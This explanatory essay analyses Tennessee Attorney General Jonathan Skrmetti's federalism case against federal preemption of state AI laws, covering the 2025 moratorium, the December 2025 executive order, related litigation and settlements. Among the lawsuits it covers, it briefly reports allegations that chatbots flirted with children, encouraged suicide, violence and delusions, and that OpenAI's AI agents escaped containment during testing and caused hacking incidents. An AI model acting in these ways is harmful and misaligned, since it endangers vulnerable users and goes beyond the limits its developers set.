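# Jonathan Skrmetti's federalism case for keeping state authority over artificial intelligence

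## Skrmetti's office and the federal attempts to stop state AI laws

Since May 2025, Jonathan Skrmetti, the Republican attorney general of Tennessee, has opposed a series of federal attempts to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence, most of them by his own party. Congress has passed no general AI law, while states under both parties have passed many narrow ones, such as laws on sexual deepfakes or on software that screens job applicants. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws argue that so many differing rules slow the industry. Skrmetti objects that the bans came with no federal rules to replace the state laws.

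### An appointed attorney general

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under state consumer protection and antitrust law. Most states elect their attorney general, but Tennessee's Supreme Court appoints one for an eight-year term, and Skrmetti holds the post until 2030. In an interview for *On the AGenda*, a podcast from the law firm Steptoe, he said this arrangement tends to make the office "a little bit nerdier" and less partisan, and that companies relying on their friendship with the governor get nowhere with an attorney general who doesn't need votes. He was describing his own office, though, and he acknowledged that Tennessee's conservative legislature has drawn it into more politically charged litigation than it used to handle.

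Skrmetti had been a federal prosecutor, a partner in a private firm, the office's chief deputy and then chief counsel to Governor Bill Lee. He had also taught cyber law part-time, which he now considers probably the most useful part of that background. He told students that law always lags behind technology, and that clumsy attempts to catch up produce bad law that holds back innovation. Many opponents of state AI laws would accept that premise. Skrmetti takes it as a reason to have a few clear prohibitions, announced in advance, and for regulators otherwise not to interfere.

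As attorney general, Skrmetti also has a stake in the outcome. A federal ban on enforcing state AI laws would take power from attorneys general in particular, so it is unsurprising that dozens of them, from both parties, signed letters opposing one. Their arguments may still be right, but the wording of each proposal is better evidence of that than the number of signatures.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

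Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law gives way where Congress says it must or where the two conflict. Courts also recognize a broader kind, field preemption, where federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave states no room to regulate it.

How much authority states keep over AI depends largely on whether Congress sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Federal law sets a ceiling for medical devices, and Charlie Bullock explains in *AI Federalism* (2025) that a state may not impose a requirement on a device that differs from the federal one. If Congress had set a floor instead, a state could require an extra safety test but could not waive a federal one.

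The 2025 proposal on AI fits neither description comfortably. It would have worked as a ceiling, but with no federal standard underneath.

### The moratorium of 2025

That proposal, known as the moratorium, began as a few lines in a large budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the text on 14 May 2025 by 29 votes to 24, along party lines. The text, as reproduced in the National Law Review, provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the bill became law.

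Two days later Skrmetti and John Formella of New Hampshire, both Republicans, and Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, both Democrats, sent Congress a letter of protest. Another 36 attorneys general signed it, bringing the total to 40, of whom 37 represented states and the other three represented the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. They argued that states had developed their AI laws over years, in consultation with industry and consumers, that the fast-changing technology would raise further problems nobody could yet foresee, and that Congress would be removing these protections without a workable federal framework to replace them. In his office's announcement, *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), Skrmetti added that state and federal efforts combined had been "at best, barely enough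 to protect consumers from Big Tech".

The same announcement overstated the ban's effect when it warned that AI would be left "entirely unregulated at any level". Existing federal law would have stayed in force, and the moratorium made an exception for generally applicable state law, meaning law that does not single out AI. Tennessee could still have enforced a statute against fraud, for example, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the fraudulent message. But it could not have enforced a rule written specifically for chatbots, such as a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. When Skrmetti said on the Steptoe podcast that the moratorium would have taken the states "completely off the table" for ten years, he ignored that exception, which covers much of the law that attorneys general use every day. The narrower complaint, that Congress offered nothing to replace the AI-specific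 laws it would have frozen, is accurate.

The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that the bill's drafters changed the moratorium shortly before the vote. The revised version covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems that had entered interstate commerce, but exempted those that impose criminal penalties. States could therefore still have prosecuted the makers of criminal deepfakes, but laws that let victims sue might have been blocked.

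Senators tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. States would have to comply with the moratorium to get the money. Tying it to a grant also had a procedural use, because a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its contents must bear on spending or revenue. A condition on a grant comes closer to meeting that requirement than a plain ban on state laws does.

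Skrmetti spoke against the Senate version at a June press conference with Nick Brown, the Democratic attorney general of Washington State, and Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. He said it would leave Americans "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech" for ten years. He also said that he wanted the United States to be dominant in AI, and he based his case on checks and balances. *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, the Senate Commerce Committee's account of the event, lists laws that opponents considered at risk, including rules on political deepfakes, privacy-law provisions on automated decisions, and even laws on how a state government buys and uses AI. States could still have passed such laws, but they would have had little reason to do so because they could not have enforced them.

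Blackburn then negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee. It shortened the ban from ten years to five, called it a "temporary pause" and added exceptions. Blackburn dropped the deal almost at once, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

It is hard to say how much the attorneys general contributed to this. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) notes that the vote came after they and state legislators of both parties had rallied against the measure. On the podcast, Skrmetti put Blackburn "at the heart of the effort" and said only that the attorneys general had weighed in meaningfully. The lopsided count also makes the opposition look somewhat stronger than it was. Cruz still wanted preemption but voted to strike the provision once the deal had collapsed.

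Bullock argues that the moratorium on state AI laws had no precedent because it would have overridden state law so broadly without putting a federal policy in its place. Bullock acknowledges that Congress did something similar in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting back federal rules on the same things. But that law covered a narrow, well-understood category and left alone state rules on other matters, such as airport zoning and lost luggage.

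### The defense bill

Republicans in Congress made the next attempt on 20 November 2025, when they tried, at President Trump's request, to add a preemption clause to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. The clause's text was still secret when Bullock wrote about it that week.

On 25 November the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general, including Skrmetti. They warned of scams and harmful conversations with chatbots, with children and the elderly most exposed, and pointed to state laws that already address these harms. They argued that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would keep states from responding quickly to new risks, and asked Congress to work with the states on federal regulation. This is close to Skrmetti's own position on the podcast, where he called "one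 uniform set of rules" the ideal and said state enforcement protects people in the interim.

Congress left the clause out of the final bill. By then the White House had also drafted an executive order to preempt state AI laws. The draft leaked on 20 November, the same day as the push in Congress, and the administration then seemed to set it aside, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

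### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, by Simon, Levi and colleagues, describes the order's instructions to federal agencies. The U.S. attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to the BEAD broadband money left over once they had met their main building goals. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national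 reporting standard for AI models. White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

The executive order does not cancel any state law, and a president has no power to do so. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) points out that only Congress can legislate. The order therefore has to work through powers the executive branch already has. The Justice Department can sue, but a judge decides the case. An agency can override state law by regulation only as far as Congress has authorized it to, and conditions on federal grants must satisfy the Constitution's limits on federal spending. In the meantime, companies must keep obeying state law.

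Six days after the signing, Tennessee joined 22 other attorneys general in a comment to the FCC. They were responding to an inquiry the commission had opened in September, before the order, though the order had made the question more pressing. They argued that the FCC has no authority to preempt state AI laws and that doing so would damage state interests, according to National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025). The May letter had 40 signatures, the November letter had 36, and the comment had 23. Only two of the 23 attorneys general, Tennessee's and Utah's, were Republicans, so far fewer Republicans signed with Skrmetti in December than in May. The counts are not fully comparable, because fewer officials may bother with an agency inquiry than with a letter to Congress.

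### What the order has led to

The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline. The department's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the legal grounds Trump had set out for challenging state laws: that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful".

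The third ground has mattered most so far. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to guard against discrimination by software used in areas such as lending and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it makes companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not argue that federal AI policy overrides Colorado's. Other states would therefore have learned little from a victory about their power to regulate AI in general.

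Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had led the May letter with Skrmetti, agreed that day to pause enforcement, and a court order blocked it three days later. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which is sympathetic to the challenge, counts this as the task force's first win, though it was a limited one because no court had decided whether the law was valid. In May the state replaced the act with a weaker one built around notices to consumers, so the federal filing helped to bring down the most ambitious state AI law. It is less clear whether the executive order deserves the credit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement never mentioned the task force, and that Commerce had still not released its list of onerous laws, due on 11 March.

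Minnesota has so far kept its ban on "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. Violations carry penalties of $500,000 each. xAI sued in July on free speech grounds, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department backed the company in August. That support is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not go after state laws protecting consumers and children. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, and the company has appealed.

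The agencies have moved slowly. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that by the end of November 2026 the campaign still rested entirely on executive documents rather than any statute.

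*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found no sign by June that the administration had withheld any money from states. It also found no sign of court action, which overlooks the action in Colorado. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Still, the threat of losing funds seems to have had some effect, mostly in Republican-run states. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funds. In Tennessee, Skrmetti's state, legislators removed most of a bill on the most advanced AI models after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Federal pressure thus weakened the bill without any federal law having preempted it.

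## Protecting consumers and children while there are no federal rules

Skrmetti's main objection to the moratorium is that it would stop states from enforcing AI rules before Congress has written any, leaving the public to rely on the companies' judgment. He made this case in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the measure, first in an interview with Tony Perkins, who heads the conservative Family Research Council, and the next day at the press conference with Cantwell and Blackburn. He argued that technology moves faster than Congress and that the big technology companies, given their past behavior, can't be counted on to restrain themselves. The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated’* (2025) reports that he told Perkins the moratorium would "leave a vacuum that a few giant Big Tech companies can fill".

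Skrmetti's claim about Congress has held up so far. He told Perkins that Congress was incapable of regulating new technology "in any meaningful sense", and almost eighteen months later it has still not passed a general AI law.

Skrmetti's argument is weaker when he suggests that only the states are overseeing AI companies. On the Steptoe podcast he called the states "the only line of defense" between very powerful companies and people who don't understand the risks. But federal agencies can also use general laws against AI companies. In October 2026 the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Such demands fall far short of rules, but they are a form of federal oversight.

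Skrmetti expects that states would still need the power to enforce a federal law, because federal agencies have limited resources. He gives the example of consumer finance, where the federal government had taken over nearly all enforcement and changes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have since left a gap. But he admitted that filling this gap is not among Tennessee's highest priorities. That makes the example awkward, since a state with the authority to act may still leave a problem alone because its lawyers are busy elsewhere.

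### The social media precedent

Skrmetti's distrust of the companies comes mostly from social media, where he thinks regulators did "a really poor job" and acted years too late. He knows the case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, best. In 2021 newspapers reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, particularly girls. That November the Tennessee Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021) that Skrmetti's predecessor, Herbert Slatery, was leading a national investigation. Tennessee and dozens of other states sued Meta in October 2023. The parties announced a settlement on 26 August 2026, four weeks into Tennessee's own trial in Nashville, according to the law firm Baker Donelson, and in the second week of a federal trial in California.

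Meta agreed to pay states up to $17.1 billion in a settlement, with at least $12.1 billion guaranteed over ten years, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The states will receive the other $5 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award to Texas (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Tennessee's share of $751.9 million goes into a new fund for children's mental health and safety, according to Axios' *Tennessee will get $751.9 million from Meta settlement* (2026). The guaranteed payments average only about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

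Skrmetti told Fox Business, in *Meta’s $18B settlement could be first ‘domino’ for Big Tech*, that the design changes were "way more important than the money". *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) describes the main ones. Teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and by default cannot use either between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will turn off notifications during school hours unless a parent changes the setting, hide the number of likes on teenagers' posts, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also get better at detecting children under 13, and teenagers who pretend to be adults. An independent auditor will report on whether Meta complies, and the states can go back to court if it does not.

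State attorneys general won this much without a new act of Congress, though not with state law alone. Some of their claims relied on a federal law, which Congress lets states enforce, against collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Calvert also reports objections to governing this way. Some critics say the First Amendment would have stopped a legislature from imposing several of the changes. Others say stricter age checks threaten privacy, and one complaint is that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". Meta's obligations end after ten years.

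However, Meta settled nearly five years after Slatery announced the investigation, even though no moratorium held the states back during that time. A child who was 13 at the start was almost an adult by the time Meta agreed to change anything. Skrmetti can fairly say that a ten-year ban on enforcement would make a slow process far slower, but social media is a poor example of states protecting people promptly when Congress fails to.

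People also disagree about how much harm the delay did. Skrmetti said on the Steptoe podcast that children's mental health statistics "just fall off a cliff", and cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds social media largely responsible. Other researchers doubt that the effect is so large. Teenagers' mental health worsened while they were taking up these apps, but other things changed during that time, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. The settlement did not resolve the question, and Meta still denies wrongdoing.

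The cause of the national trend matters less for part of the legal case. Skrmetti told NewsChannel 5 that the state had evidence that Meta knew its product was dangerous and misled the public about it. A company can deceive parents about a risk to some children even if its product does not explain a national trend. The policy argument depends more on the science, because waiting for Congress is worse the more harm occurs in the meantime.

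### Chatbots and children

Skrmetti has tried to move earlier on AI. In May 2025 he joined 27 other attorneys general in questioning Meta about reports that its AI characters had held graphic sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. In August he led a group of 44 attorneys general in a letter to Meta, OpenAI, Google and most of the other big chatbot companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that internal Meta documents had permitted the company's chatbots to flirt and act out romances with children as young as eight. The attorneys general also cited allegations that other chatbots had encouraged teenagers toward suicide and murder. They conceded that government had been too slow on social media and promised not to repeat the mistake.

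Skrmetti objected to the policy more than the technology. He said that a company can fix an algorithm that goes wrong, but that in this case people running a company had approved the conduct in writing.

A letter like this has no legal force. On the podcast, Skrmetti described it as "planting a marker", so that a company that ignores it cannot later claim that a lawsuit surprised it. He thinks this is fairer than suing at once, because his office's legal tools are so heavy-handed. It also lets the state regulate at very little cost, provided the companies believe that the attorneys general could win in court.

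He also argues that chatbots may be more dangerous to children than social media. According to EIN Presswire's *Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti Warns of AI Risks to Children* (2026), a June press release about another podcast appearance, he reasons that social media apps use content to hold a child's attention, while chatbots adapt to each child's moods and weaknesses and can reinforce harmful thoughts. He wants companies to accept a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. He also sees promise in AI tutors and even therapeutic chatbots, and opposes blanket restrictions.

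### When software replaces the price-fixing meeting

Skrmetti's other AI examples concern prices. In traditional price fixing, competitors have to tell each other what they charge and agree not to undercut one another. In two antitrust cases that Tennessee joined, federal and state governments alleged that an intermediary made much of that communication unnecessary.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily recommendations on what rent to charge. The Justice Department alleged that competing landlords supplied it with private data, which the software used to set rents. Suppose two landlords on the same street both have empty apartments. Normally neither knows exactly what the other's tenants pay, and each has a reason to cut its rent first. If both follow a program that draws on both sets of leases, the program can steer them away from undercutting each other without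 their ever speaking. The department said the software also had features that limited price cuts. It alleged that landlords coordinated directly as well, by sharing sensitive information with competitors at meetings RealPage hosted.

Skrmetti thinks a "black box" should not make collusion legal. RealPage denies colluding. Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, notes that landlords were free to ignore the software's recommendations and quotes RealPage's lawyer as saying that the company's use of anonymized data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

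In November 2025 RealPage settled with the Justice Department without paying damages or admitting fault. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and to train its software on private data only if the data is at least a year old. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). Tennessee and the other states in the case were not part of the deal and continued to sue. In June LivCor, a property manager that had used the software for about 1,200 apartments in Tennessee, agreed to a $7 million settlement with nine states, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Announces $7 Million Settlement with LivCor Over Rent-Pricing Manipulation* (2026). LivCor also promised to stop using software that relies on competitors' private prices, and to help the states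 with their case against RealPage.

The states had reached a similar deal in November 2025 with Greystar, the country's largest property manager. Greystar had already settled with the Justice Department for no money, and then paid the nine states $7 million. These sums are small for companies of this size, but they show why Skrmetti wants states to have their own enforcement powers, since a state that can sue separately can continue its case after the federal government settles.

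Agri Stats is a less convincing AI case. Skrmetti said at the June press conference that meat producers had used AI to fix prices through the company. The Justice Department describes a more ordinary practice, in which Agri Stats took figures on prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems, standardized them, and sent them back to the processors in detailed reports. Each processor could see almost everything its rivals were doing, while restaurants and grocers could not buy the same information. The department says this went on for decades. Under a settlement proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats would have to stop supplying private price data and offer most of its other information to meat buyers as well. The reports could let competitors coordinate without meeting or using AI, and antitrust law still applied.

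### Whether existing laws are enough

The main weakness in Skrmetti's argument is that his cases rely on laws that don't single out AI, and the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. RealPage and Agri Stats are antitrust cases, and Tennessee sued Meta under the state's Consumer Protection Act (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *TN AG Skrmetti Leads Coalition in Filing Lawsuits against Big Tech*, 2023). A supporter of the moratorium could agree with everything Skrmetti says about Instagram and rent software and still answer that Congress would have left him the laws he used.

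In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Skrmetti conceded that traditional laws "clearly encompass" some of this behavior and that states could invoke the exception. But he expected technology companies to argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case about a product with an AI component.

This seems likely enough. A company facing a penalty in the billions has every reason to try the argument, and more and more products contain some AI. Even if the company lost, it would gain time, and Tennessee's case against Meta took nearly three years to reach trial without such a dispute. However, Congress could solve much of this problem by writing a clearer exception. The risk of litigation is a reason to object to the moratorium's wording, but it does not by itself justify keeping laws written specifically for AI.

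Skrmetti also replied that AI products are becoming so sophisticated that there is "no guarantee" that states could keep up with existing tools. Consumer protection law works best against a company that has misled people, so it is harder to use against one that promises very little about its chatbot. States can also sue over unfair practices, but they have to persuade a judge, usually after the harm, that a design was unfair. A specific rule sets out beforehand what a company may not do, which is how Skrmetti says he would like to regulate. California and New York, for example, passed laws aimed at rent-setting software while the antitrust case was still going on. Cantwell counted similar city bans among the rules that the moratorium would have suspended.

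Still, Skrmetti mostly predicted gaps in existing law, and he did not name a harmful chatbot or pricing program that it had already failed to cover. The closest example in his remarks was the imitation of artists' work and voices, which Tennessee had addressed with a new law, the ELVIS Act.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

The lawsuits that states brought against OpenAI in 2026 are a better test of how far general laws go. Florida sued in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own state courts. All of them except Arizona's are Republicans. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, particularly for children. The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions,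 gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. Texas sued later in October and California in November.

Tennessee is not a party to any of these suits, which is a little surprising given how often Skrmetti has warned the same companies. His remarks on the podcast suggest possible reasons. His office has a small consumer protection staff and sometimes has to hire outside firms, and he prefers to warn a company before suing it. But on 23 October he and 39 other attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a platform on which users talk to invented personalities. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Fights to Protect Children and Consumers in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they want the court to address child safety and what happens to users' private conversations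 before anyone buys the business.

The suits against OpenAI weaken the claim that states need AI-specific laws to act at all. Zweifel-Keegan finds that the core allegations rest on ordinary consumer protection law and follow the theory that worked against Meta. A moratorium with an exception for general laws might have delayed these claims but should not have blocked them. The states have also moved faster than before. Florida sued less than four years after ChatGPT's release, while Tennessee sued over Instagram 13 years after its launch.

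But the older laws fit some of the claims poorly. Arizona treats OpenAI's failure to contain AI agents during testing, which led to hacking incidents, as a deception of consumers. This is an indirect way to require safe testing, and a state with a law on AI testing would not need it. Arkansas and Montana also rely on newer privacy laws that protect minors. Montana's requires consent before a company uses design features to keep a minor online longer. These laws do not single out AI, so the exception would probably have covered them, though a company could have contested that too.

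In a statement included in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. If a court decides that consumer protection law does not cover what the company did, Skrmetti will have the example he lacked in June 2025.

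## States as laboratories and as a check on concentrated power

Skrmetti also defends state authority as part of the structure of American government, a reason that would apply even if existing law covered every harm from AI. He makes three different claims under the name of federalism: that states can try out policies and learn from one another, that a state can continue a case when the federal government drops it, and that powerful companies, like governments, need someone to check them.

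These claims don't all lead to the same conclusion. States must have different rules to serve as laboratories, but they could serve as backup enforcers of a single national rule. Checking a powerful company requires a strong enough government, which need not be a state.

### Fifty laboratories

The Washington Stand reports that Skrmetti described the states to Perkins as "50 laboratories of democracy" and called this one of the country's strengths. The idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice and let the state refuse one if existing sellers already met the demand. Brandeis thought a state should be free to try new economic policies, since the rest of the country would not share the risk.

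The Oklahoma law was not a model of good policy, since it protected established ice companies from a newcomer, but Brandeis was defending the state's freedom to try it. His argument works best when a failed experiment hurts only the state that tried it and other states learn from the failure. But AI companies sell the same products nationwide, so one state's rule can affect people elsewhere. How much states learn from one another is also uncertain.

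### Tennessee's law on imitated voices

Skrmetti's example is the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which Governor Lee signed in March 2024, according to Nashville Scene. Tennessee already gave people rights over the commercial use of their name, photograph and likeness. The act extended those rights to their voice, including simulations of it. A producer who trains software on a singer's albums and releases a new song in that singer's voice without permission can be liable even if the song contains no sound from the albums. The act also covers people who distribute software whose main purpose is to make such imitations without authorization. It exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news and satire.

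Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, lists a private right of action, so the singer can sue without waiting for the attorney general. A record company with an exclusive contract can also sue on the singer's behalf.

Blackburn said at the June 2025 press conference that the moratorium would stop Tennessee from implementing the act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript. She may have been only partly right. The rule on voices appears to cover human mimics as well as software, so a court might have treated it as generally applicable law. The moratorium would have been more likely to block the rule on software tools.

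Illinois and California passed laws on digital replicas of performers later in 2024, but Tennessee may not have inspired them, because performers' unions and record companies were pressing for such laws in several places at once. Blackburn and Cantwell also want a federal version, the NO FAKES Act. Blackburn described the ELVIS Act as very similar to the first version of that bill, and senators had published a draft of the bill in October 2023, five months before Lee signed the Tennessee law. Tennessee may therefore have taken the idea from Congress. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that in June 2026 the administration was offering to support NO FAKES and federal laws on children's online safety if Congress blocked state AI laws.

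There is little evidence yet that the ELVIS Act works. Skrmetti and Blackburn praised it in mid-2025, as did Cochrane (2025) in a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*. None of them cited a lawsuit, a withdrawn product or a drop in imitations. The law may still deter people from cloning voices, but that would be hard to measure.

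### Whether states learn from one another

Scholars of federalism object that states often copy a law without finding out whether it worked. A legislator may borrow a bill because a neighboring state passed it, or because a lobbying group offers the same draft everywhere. Many states can then have similar laws but know very little about their effects.

The research is more encouraging than the objection suggests. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), studied the adoption of smoking restrictions in 675 American cities and found that cities both imitated and learned from one another, with imitation fading sooner. Volden's earlier *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) found that states tended to copy children's health insurance programs that had raised coverage among poor children. But officials can count insured children more easily than they can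 measure whether a chatbot law has prevented a suicide or a voice law has protected a singer's income.

State AI laws have changed, though mostly for political reasons. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that legislators had turned to narrower bills after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad ones as too hard on the industry. Legislators learned what a governor would sign, which may have little to do with what protects people. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination.

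Tennessee offers a better example of a state trying to learn. In 2026 its legislators turned two chatbot bills into requests for studies by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body. As first written, one of the bills would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI in a way that might lead it to encourage suicide, among other harms. According to its *Research Plan* (2026), TACIR will interview officials from states that have tried similar measures and submit a final report in January 2027. This is close to the benefit Skrmetti claims for state authority. Most of the laws are too new to offer much evidence, but a ten-year ban on enforcing them would have left TACIR with even less to study.

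### A second enforcer

Skrmetti's stronger example of a state carrying on without the federal government is the antitrust case that the Justice Department and a large group of states brought against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. After the department settled, Tennessee and other states took the case through trial. Skrmetti says in PYMNTS's *States Put Big Tech’s AI Advantage Under New Scrutiny* that the case would not have reached the same outcome without the states, and that thanks to federalism, "we don’t have to worry about all our eggs being in one basket".

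He did not mean this as a rebuke to the department. He told PYMNTS that open conflict between federal and state enforcers is bad and that he hopes they will return to a more collaborative model. But states are useful as a backup partly because they can disagree with the department. If they had deferred to it over Live Nation, the case would have ended when the department settled.

States also need enough lawyers to act as a backup, and Skrmetti's office has few. He said on the Steptoe podcast that, without outside help, a single trial would have occupied nearly all of his consumer protection staff. He expects states to take on more antitrust work as federal resources shrink, so they may have to fill in more often with the same small staff.

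But the moratorium would have left antitrust law alone, so the Live Nation case is weak evidence that states need their own AI laws. Where there are no federal AI rules, states have no federal enforcement to back up. If Congress writes such rules, the case is a good reason to let state attorneys general enforce them, as Skrmetti wants, but it doesn't justify letting each state write its own.

### Power in private hands

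Skrmetti also argued more generally on the podcast that America was founded on the idea that "the concentration of power is inherently dangerous", and that this applies to companies as well as government. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, he thanked her for defending the power of states to check companies that he thinks may be "the most powerful corporations in human history".

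Skrmetti supports the consumer welfare standard in antitrust law, a test of whether a company's conduct harms consumers, because he doesn't want enforcers to sue a company merely for being big and unpopular. He also accepts that the most advanced AI models cost so much to build that some concentration is unavoidable, and concludes that regulators must watch the companies more closely. Closer oversight makes sense if dissatisfied customers have few competitors to turn to.

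But the Constitution's checks and balances restrain governments, which can tax and imprison people, while Skrmetti wants a government to restrain companies, which don't have those powers. A conservative who fears government more than companies like Google could agree that concentrated power is dangerous and still reject state AI laws. Regulation can also make concentration worse, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a start-up can. Cochrane considers the rules in California and Colorado particularly harmful to small developers. A legislature can reduce this problem by exempting small companies.

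### What makes the argument conservative

The laboratories argument has supporters in both parties. Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general, used it at the same press conference as Skrmetti, where Brown defended his state's laws on political deepfakes and fabricated sexual images. He accepted that Congress can override state AI laws, but thought it shouldn't do so without other federal protections.

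Skrmetti's view of states as a check on concentrated power grew out of a longer quarrel with federal agencies. He said on the podcast that when he took office he wanted Tennessee to be as self-governing as possible, and that resisting agencies that overreached was one of his favorite parts of the job. He favors two legal doctrines that limit agencies. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency. The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. Both could help a state resist an agency that tried to cancel the state's AI laws on the president's instructions.

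He also shares the administration's goal of staying ahead of China. He told Perkins that China was developing its own AI products and that he did not want lawsuits or legislation to "kneecap the American industry".

Skrmetti admits that Tennessee has less reason to sue the federal government now, because its elected leaders and the Trump administration share many priorities. He thinks federal overreach continues under every president but affects different states, so Democratic states are now the ones challenging it. This admission weakens his claim to be defending the structure of government, since a consistent defender would also object to overreach whose results he liked. Skrmetti seems to see the problem. He wishes Democratic states would push the two doctrines harder, because he expects to need them again.

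Skrmetti has been more consistent on AI. In December 2025, he joined a mostly Democratic coalition against FCC preemption. The Tennessee Attorney General (2026) announced in May that the state had also joined a coalition against the federal KIDS Act, which the coalition warned would broadly preempt state laws on online harms to minors, including harms from AI chatbots. However, signing a letter carries much less political risk than suing a friendly administration.

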